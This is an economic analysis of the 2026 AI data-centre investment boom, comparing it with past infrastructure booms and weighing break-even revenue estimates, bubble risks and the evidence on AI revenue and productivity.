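Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the data center buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point.

He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the American economy. To separate the boom from normal purchases, he counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of it. The model calculates how the remaining demand affects incomes, prices and interest rates. With the economy already at full employment, the Fed keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which discourages other investment such as housing.

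Including the rise in share prices doubles the estimated effect on GDP to about 0.6%, because people spend more when their investments gain value. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in US public companies' value since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The larger estimate depends on how much of the stock market's rise the AI boom caused, which is harder to establish than server purchases.

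Furman expects the effect of the buildout alone to reach 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028 if the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP. If the spending grows by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect would be about 0.7%. He cautions that this is one model, and that trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would make the effect smaller.

An earlier calculation of his gave a very different impression. It found that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without data centers and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation appears to subtract the investment but not the imports that came with it. It also doesn't show how the economy would have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates would probably have encouraged other investment.

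Estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 conflict similarly. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft attributes essentially all US growth to AI infrastructure, while Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about one fifth of growth over the year. The smaller estimate, about 0.4 percentage points, fits better with Furman's model.

None of this includes the benefits of using AI. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), similarly attributes the recent rise in productivity growth to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but it finds that AI demand had raised prices enough to affect overall inflation.

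### Peaks, averages and totals

Most historical comparisons measure spending as a share of GDP, but some use a boom's peak year and others use an average over decades. In the table, the averages for earlier booms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. The last row uses Vanguard's capex figures and Wachter and Wachter's GDP estimates.

| Boom | Peak year | Average | Years averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
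| US railroads | up to 6%, disputed | 2.4% | 1865–1890 |
| Electrification | – | 1.1% | 1905–1925 |
| Highways | – | 1.6% | 1956–1973 |
| Apollo program | under 0.7% | – | – |
| Telecoms | 1.0–1.5% | 0.8% | 1996–2003 |
| Five technology companies | 2.5% | 1.6% | 2024–2026 |

On average, the AI boom so far is about twice the size of the telecoms boom and two thirds the size of the railroad boom. But it has lasted three years, while the railroad average covers 25 years and includes several slumps.

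Columbia Business School's account of Van Nieuwerburgh's work mixes up averages and peaks. It describes his projected AI average of 2.8% of GDP as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but the 2.4% in his draft is the railroads' average. Using multi-year totals causes bigger errors. A figure of about 20% of GDP for Britain's railway mania of the 1840s covers about four years of building, so the yearly share was nearer 5%. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* avoids this by dividing each program's highest single year of spending by that year's GDP.

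In his September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh raised his projection for average AI spending to 3.6% of GDP for 2025 to 2032, which would exceed the average of every earlier boom he considers. The projected total is $10.3 trillion, most of which has not been spent yet. That is nearly $1.3 trillion a year, about one and a half times the $840 billion that Furman measures now.

### Railroads

Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts the railroad boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3% of GDP. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst cited by Advisor Perspectives (2025), gives a peak of 6%. The four companies' spending in 2026, at 2.3% of GDP, is within Ahamed's range but well under half of Kedrosky's peak. Both railroad figures rely on historians' reconstructions of GDP, because official US national accounts go back only to 1929.

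Railroads paid for construction mainly by selling bonds and shares, many of them to investors in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The federal government helped with loans and large land grants. Companies laid about 33,000 miles of track in a few years around 1870, often through areas with few customers. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company, which was financing the Northern Pacific Railway, failed and set off a panic. About a quarter of American railroads went bankrupt in the depression that followed, and many bondholders lost money.

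Railroad track remained useful after its builders went bankrupt. Courts and creditors usually reorganized the debts while the trains kept running, and a new owner could earn money from the line for decades. The national network kept growing until the First World War. The buyer of a failed data center would also get a building and a power connection of lasting value, but would soon have to replace the servers.

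The railroads also depended on outside money from the start, because a new line has no income until trains run. The four technology companies already had large, profitable businesses when their boom began. Their combined operating income was about $128 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even after Meta's legal settlement.

### Telecoms

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the closest comparison in time and technology. Slok (2026) estimates in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that telecoms spending peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000. Kedrosky puts the peak at 1%, and Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. The estimates probably differ because they cover different companies or equipment. Spending by publicly traded US telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, which fits Slok's figure. On any of these estimates, the technology companies' spending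 in 2026 is a larger share of GDP than telecoms spending was at its peak.

The telecom boom lasted about five years. New competitors sold shares and high-yield bonds to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic, which they expected to grow much faster than it did. Equipment makers also lent money to their customers. When funding ran out, many builders failed, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002, and their shareholders lost nearly everything. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% from its peak and took 15 years to recover.

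In 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber. Much of the rest came into use later, as buyers bought networks cheaply and internet traffic grew. Buried cable remains usable for years, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the electronics at each end, whereas AI chips lose value while unused.

So far, cloud companies have had the opposite problem, because customers want more capacity than the companies can supply. They are also much stronger financially than the telecoms start-ups were, though the difference is narrowing because their capital spending is growing faster than their cash from operations.

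### The Apollo program

Apollo, the US program to land people on the Moon, ran from 1961 to 1972. The entire budget of the space agency NASA, which included Apollo and other programs, peaked at roughly 0.7% of GDP in 1966. The four companies are spending more than three times as large a share of GDP as NASA did that year.

Apollo cost about $26 billion over its whole run, equal to 3% of GDP in 1966. The four companies' spending is 2.3% of GDP for a single year, so comparing the two percentages would make Apollo wrongly appear to be the larger effort.

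Taxpayers financed Apollo, so no investors expected a return. NASA retired the rockets but kept using the Florida launch site for later programs. Apollo is a poor guide to the economic effects of AI spending, mainly because its money went largely to American workers and contractors. A dollar spent on Apollo added far more directly to US GDP than a dollar spent on imported servers.

The highway program is closer to AI spending in size and left more behind. The 1.6% average can't refer to the interstate system alone, although the March draft describes it that way, because it would amount to more than $200 billion over the period, and the government's final estimate for building the interstates was about $129 billion. It probably includes other roads.

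### Lasting assets and the gains from them

Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), objects to the railroad comparison because "we aren’t building century-long infrastructure". Long-lived assets, such as buildings and power equipment, make up about a third of the cost of the AI campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes and only a quarter of Microsoft's latest capex. If the same range applied to all four companies, their spending on such assets would be about 0.6% to 0.8% of GDP. That is similar to the telecoms average and about a third of the railroad average, although the figures for those booms also include some short-lived equipment.

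AI companies may keep more of the benefits of their investment than earlier builders did. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that regulation eventually limited what railroads and electric utilities could charge. A factory that became far more productive with electric motors still paid a regulated price per kilowatt-hour, so the utility got no share of the extra profit. Cloud companies face no such price controls, and they sell software that uses their computing power. But they compete with each other, and GPU rental prices have fallen since 2023 without a regulator forcing them down.

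## Is the spending a bubble?

To earn a 10% return on $725 billion, the four companies would need roughly $330 billion of additional revenue a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole market for generative AI was worth nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026 and was growing very fast. Whether the spending is a bubble depends on how long that growth lasts and on what "bubble" means.

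The word "bubble" covers three claims: AI shares are overpriced, companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for, and lenders could suffer losses that spread. Any of them can be true without the others. Share prices could halve because investors expected too much, even if every data center stayed full. Meta could waste $100 billion on empty data centers and still pay its bondholders out of advertising revenue.

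| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares are overpriced | prices that only implausibly high profits could justify | profits that catch up with prices |
| Companies are building too much | idle servers, falling rents, canceled orders | full data centers at prices that cover their cost |
| Lenders' losses could spread | defaults by developers, many lenders relying on the same tenants | losses that stay with the big companies' shareholders |

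Share prices give mixed evidence of a bubble. In June, the median AI infrastructure stock traded at 26 times yearly earnings, the highest multiple since ChatGPT's launch, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 龙's report. Chip and power companies contributed more to that rise than the hyperscalers did. Alphabet was worth about $3.4 trillion at the end of October, or 21 times its annualized third-quarter operating income. Investors paying that price are counting on years of further growth, which Alphabet's recent results make plausible.

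Earnings are a less reliable measure than usual because they include paper gains on stakes in AI labs. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites an estimate that, without those gains, earnings growth in the first quarter would have been close to its five-year average of 16%. If OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower valuation, its investors would have to report losses, probably when share prices were already falling.

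There was little sign of excess capacity in 2026. GPU rents rose, and cloud companies had more demand than they could serve. But much of the year's spending will pay for data centers that open in 2027 and 2028, and the 2026 shortage can't show whether there will be demand for them.

The danger to lenders is the hardest to measure. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that new ways of financing data centers can make investors' exposures "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe". The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave a similar warning, quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*. If the hyperscalers cut spending, many of their suppliers could struggle to repay their debts. Jefferies thinks the credit market may determine when the AI investment cycle turns, 金融界 reports.

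### A break-even calculation for $725 billion

Suppose 65% of the $725 billion buys equipment that lasts six years, and 35% buys buildings and power systems that last 20. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* supports that split, estimating that computing equipment will make up $494 billion of $765 billion in AI capex in 2026. Suppose also that investors want a 10% return before tax, and that half of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff.

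| Step | Calculation | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | 471.3 ÷ 6 | 78.5 |
| Depreciation of buildings and power systems | 253.8 ÷ 20 | 12.7 |
| Return | 10% of 725 | 72.5 |
| Needed after running costs | sum of the above | 163.7 |
| **Revenue needed** | 163.7 ÷ 50% | **about 330** |

The assumption about running costs matters most and is the hardest to check. AWS had about 57% of its revenue left after running costs, before depreciation, in the first quarter of 2026, so assuming half is slightly cautious. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

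| Assumption | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| As above | about $330 billion |
| Chips last four years | about $410 billion |
| 15% return | about $400 billion |
| No return, only costs covered | about $180 billion |
| 57% of revenue left, as at AWS | about $290 billion |

If the chips last four years instead of six, the requirement rises by about a quarter. The calculation is a little too strict, though, because it assumes a return on the full $725 billion every year, even after the companies have recovered part of it. If they recovered the money in equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage, they would need about $275 billion a year with six-year chips and $355 billion with four-year chips.

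The revenue must also be new, because the companies' existing sales have to pay for earlier equipment. At the same ratio, the $410 billion spent in 2025, the $725 billion planned for 2026 and the $1.04 trillion consensus forecast for 2027 would together require about $980 billion a year in revenue. Some of the return may come from better advertising or lower costs instead of AI sales, especially at Meta.

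### What the published estimates measure

Goldman Sachs published two estimates in September that differ partly because they cover different periods. Ryan Hammond's team wrote that five companies would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). Eric Sheridan's team arrived at $1.42 trillion, which 赵 explains is the total for 2028 to 2030, or about $474 billion a year.

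Sheridan's figure is the revenue that six companies (the four plus Oracle and SpaceX) need to earn a 15% after-tax return on $1.73 trillion of spending in 2026 and 2027. Writing off equipment over five years and buildings over 15 gives depreciation of $276 billion a year. Running costs add about $34 billion, and the companies need $164 billion in pre-tax profit. Without any return, they would need revenue of $920 billion over the three years, or $307 billion a year, which is almost exactly Hammond's figure.

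Sheridan's 15% return target is easier to reach than it sounds because he applies it to only about $863 billion, half of the total outlay, which requires an after-tax profit of $129.5 billion a year. Half is a reasonable average over the equipment's life, since depreciation gradually reduces the capital still invested, but a 15% return on the full $1.73 trillion would require about $640 billion of revenue a year. Running costs in his model are also only 7% of revenue, compared with 43% at AWS. The lower figure fits a company that rents servers to a few large labs better than one that also has to develop software and serve thousands of customers.

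Other estimates cover more spending or more of the industry. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings calculate what the same six companies must earn to justify their AI investment since 2024. *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026) reports industry-wide estimates by Robert Bittencourt of the asset manager Apollo and Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's.

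| Estimate | Whose revenue | What it has to pay for | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Goldman Sachs | five companies | their AI spending, with no return | about $300 billion a year |
| Sheridan, Goldman Sachs | six companies | $1.73 trillion spent in 2026–2027 | about $474 billion a year in 2028–2030 |
| Bernstein and Cummings | six companies | $1.2 trillion spent since 2024 | $2.4–3.8 trillion over six years |
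| Bernstein and Cummings | six companies | planned spending through 2030 as well | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years |
| Bittencourt, Apollo | all sales to end users | 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028 | $1.5–2 trillion a year |
| Zandi, Moody's | the AI industry | costs and investors' returns | nearly $780 billion in 2030 |

Bittencourt's figure is so much larger mainly because he counts what the final customer pays. A user might pay an app developer, which pays an AI lab, which in turn pays a cloud company for computing, and each company needs a profit. He estimates that a gigawatt costs about $7 billion a year to run, including depreciation, but must bring in $20 billion from end users. In Sheridan's model, the cost is nearly the same, about $7.5 billion, and the cloud company needs $11.6 billion of revenue. At Bittencourt's ratio, Sheridan's $474 billion would require end users to spend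 about $820 billion. Hammond's team similarly thinks users must spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns.

The highest estimate comes from Peter Berezin of BCA Research, who reportedly suggests that spending at the current rate could require as much as $10 trillion of AI revenue a year. Under the break-even calculation's assumptions, spending $725 billion every year indefinitely would eventually require about $2.2 trillion a year, so reaching his figure would take much harsher assumptions or a far larger buildout.

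### How much AI revenue there is

Estimates of current AI revenue vary almost as much. Bernstein and Cummings put the six companies' AI revenue at $277 billion since 2024, and their growth figures imply about $180 billion for 2026. Bittencourt's growth rates imply that the whole industry now earns about $290 billion a year. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, October 2026) discusses a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist of several estimates, including Bernstein and Cummings's own. In these estimates, companies will need $2.4 to $3.0 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, five to six times current revenue. That implies current revenue of nearly $500 billion, which must be based on a much broader definition than the one Bernstein and Cummings used in September.

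The six companies' $180 billion in AI revenue is well below the $300 billion that Goldman estimates nearly the same group needs to break even. Peck (2026) also reports this shortfall from Goldman's analysis in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. But much of the equipment isn't running yet. For the new equipment to earn Sheridan's $474 billion on top of the current $180 billion, AI revenue would have to reach about $650 billion by 2029, which would take growth of a little over 50% a year.

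The labs have recently grown much faster than that. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The labs can pay much of this to cloud companies for computing, so adding the labs' revenue to cloud revenue would count that money twice.

Revenue forecasts have the same problem with definitions. Pringle cites a forecast by the bank UBS that AI revenue will exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030, after growing 30% a year for six years. That implies more than $600 billion in 2024, many times what customers then paid for generative AI. The forecast presumably includes sales of chips and other equipment, which are costs to the cloud companies, so it can't show that their customers will spend enough.

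### The argument that revenue will come too late

The sceptics make their best case when they accept that AI is useful. Cummings told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investments. Cummings and Bernstein write that only 5% of mechanical power in American factories was electric in 1900, and that it took another 30 years to reach 80%. Businesses also had to rearrange their factories to get the full benefit. AI companies can't wait that long, because most of their money goes on chips that last about six years.

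The economists calculate that the six companies' AI revenue must reach $520 to $850 billion in the next year, three to four and a half times its current level. Peck's article misstates this as tripling or quadrupling every year for a decade, which would turn the current $180 billion into more than $10 quadrillion. The one-year target is demanding, but revenue could miss it and still pay for the equipment if it grew later, while the chips worked. Spread evenly over six years, the economists' break-even total is $400 billion a year, a little more than twice the current level.

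Zandi's forecast is less severe. He expects AI revenue of $660 billion in 2030, $120 billion less than investors need. That would leave them a return of about 4%, roughly what a safe government bond pays. He puts the shortfall after tax at 18% of the equity invested and thinks AI shares could fall meaningfully, depending on how much of the shortfall investors already expect. His forecast assumes growth slows soon, since the generative AI market would reach about $600 billion by August 2027 if it tripled once more.

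Dec Mullarkey of SLC Management had similar doubts about Meta's spending in April. Goldman counters that consumer AI agents such as Meta's Muse can earn money from subscriptions, advertising and shopping, according to 金融界. Those businesses are still mostly plans, so Mullarkey's doubts remain reasonable.

Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race might peak in 2026. A peak would not settle whether the spending is a bubble, because companies might also spend less once they had built enough to meet demand.

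### The argument that customers have already ordered the capacity

The optimists' best evidence is that earlier spending has paid off and customers have signed contracts for more. According to 金融界's account of Sheridan's report, investors increasingly agree that capex from 2023 to 2025 has earned good returns. Current computing prices are well above the level he assumes for the long term. 赵 says Morgan Stanley assumes yearly revenue of $22.9 billion per gigawatt from renting out GPUs, twice what the companies need to reach Sheridan's target return of 15%. Prices could therefore fall by nearly half before the companies missed that target.

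AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had a combined contract backlog of $1.69 trillion in June. Sheridan calculates that the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, equal to 59% of that backlog. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet, so each company's backlog exceeds the revenue it needs even if it signs no new contracts.

This comparison makes the companies' position look stronger than it is, because they will earn much of the backlog before 2028. Alphabet expects to earn just over 55% of Google Cloud's backlog by September 2028. That leaves at most about $370 billion for 2028 and later, less than the roughly $400 billion Alphabet needs in Sheridan's model. Alphabet will probably sign new contracts before then, and some of its equipment will serve Search instead of cloud customers. But existing orders don't guarantee the return, and a large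 share of them depends on labs that still need investors' money.

Sheridan's model also leaves out leases and separately financed projects. Zhao puts such AI commitments at about $3 trillion across the industry, and they also have to earn back what they cost. If chips lasted only three years, the revenue needed in Sheridan's model would rise from $474 billion to about $635 billion a year. Goldman recommends buying the shares of all six companies.

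Brent Thill of Jefferies called the bear thesis "garbage" in April. According to Bisnow, he also told the Wall Street Journal that rising costs were good for suppliers and "not good for the people who are assembling all the pieces". The two remarks are compatible, because demand for AI can be real while most of the profit goes to the companies that sell chips and memory.

### Are businesses getting their money's worth?

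Businesses will keep paying for AI only if it saves or earns them more than it costs. On earnings calls for the first quarter of 2026, about 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity, according to 龙. Only 11% quantified a productivity gain in a particular use, up from 10% a quarter earlier, and 2% quantified the effect on earnings, up from 1%.

Daily use of AI was also lower than the revenue figures might suggest, at 12.6% of people in a survey, up two percentage points in a year. Workers put their total productivity gain from AI at 2.2%, up from 1.6% the year before. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true gain could be higher or lower.

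If workers' estimate were right and the whole gain reached output, it would be worth about $700 billion a year in the United States. Customers would pay AI suppliers only part of that, because they would have no reason to buy if they kept none of the gain. That could support today's AI revenue, but probably not the $1.5 to $2 trillion that Bittencourt thinks the industry needs, even with other countries' spending. Reaching that level would require productivity gains several times larger, or much more spending on AI for entertainment and other personal uses.

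Apollo's own chief economist was much gloomier than Bittencourt. In October, he wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in Slashdot, *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). He also saw no sign of faster productivity growth, and he warned that mainstream companies are pulling back on AI spending (Moore, *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, 2026).

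Some companies have become more careful with AI spending. Uber used up its annual AI budget in one quarter, and Bernstein and Cummings report that AT&T is moving more of its work to open-source models. At a Goldman conference in September, companies described a change from using as many tokens as possible to getting more value from each one. Goldman expects this to increase adoption by making AI more worthwhile for each customer. That may happen eventually, but cutting waste immediately lowers suppliers' revenue.

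You and Bye suggest that coding agents may explain the jump in lab revenue in 2026. That would explain how revenue could grow quickly despite weak results elsewhere, since software developers would be buying heavily while most other businesses were still experimenting. Demand from developers is real, but the larger revenue targets probably require other industries to buy heavily too.

### What falling prices do to the return

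By June, OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting token prices to compete with each other. If a lab halves its price, customers have to use twice as many tokens for its revenue to stay the same. Goldman expects customers to find enough new uses for cheaper AI, from simple tasks that need only a cheap model to difficult ones for which they will still pay more.

For a cloud company, revenue per gigawatt matters more than the price of a token. Suppose a gigawatt of servers earns $12 billion a year from tokens. If the price halves but better software doubles the number of tokens those servers can produce, revenue can stay at $12 billion, provided customers buy twice as many. If the price falls by three quarters and output still only doubles, revenue drops to $6 billion, slightly below the break-even level in Sheridan's model.

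Competition could push prices down faster than efficiency improves. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus compares the business to airlines, which millions of people value but which have high costs, many competitors and thin margins. Fortune also reports that Chinese AI companies are catching up with American ones. The comparison with airlines doesn't yet fit cloud computing, since Google Cloud has a 36% operating margin, although a shortage supports that margin.

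### The risk of spending too little

A company may rationally spend more than its data centers are likely to earn, because falling behind in AI could damage its existing business. Sheridan described the biggest companies as "almost living in fear of being disrupted", according to DIGIT. He said they were spending as much for defense as for offense.

Alphabet has the most obvious reason to worry about spending too little on AI. Google's advertising and other consumer services earn about $157 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If spending too little added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing half of that, the expected loss would be about $7.8 billion a year. That equals the annual depreciation on $47 billion of servers, so Alphabet could justify buying them even if they brought in no new revenue.

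The other three can make similar calculations. Microsoft could lose office software customers to a competitor with better AI, Amazon could lose cloud customers if it lacks the capacity to serve them, and Meta could lose users' attention to another company's AI agent. But if all four spend more to protect themselves, they may end up with the same market shares and far more servers than customers will pay for. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research showing that competition for future profits can produce unusually large investment even when demand is very uncertain. The companies could therefore overbuild even if each acts rationally, and each may keep spending after it has begun to doubt the industry's total return.

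### What would happen if frontier training slowed?

AI revenue can grow because models improve or because more people start using existing models. You and Bye argue that if progress stopped, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as use spread. They think that if OpenAI and Anthropic together earned more than $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models then stopped improving. This is their judgment, not the result of detailed modeling, and the revenue may come too late to pay for chips bought in 2026.

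Slower training would also directly reduce the labs' need for computing power. That would have hurt more from 2023 to 2025, when, according to Goldman, most of the spending went to training capacity for a few labs. In 2026 and 2027, more of the demand comes from running models for users. While capacity is short, a lab that trains less can use the same chips to serve customers, so a modest slowdown probably wouldn't leave many chips idle.

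Sheridan's team expects the six companies to invest another $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030. That spending is riskier than the spending through 2027 because the case for it depends much more on AI learning to do work it can't do yet. If the leading models stopped improving, cheaper competitors would also have time to catch up, and prices could fall even as more people used AI.
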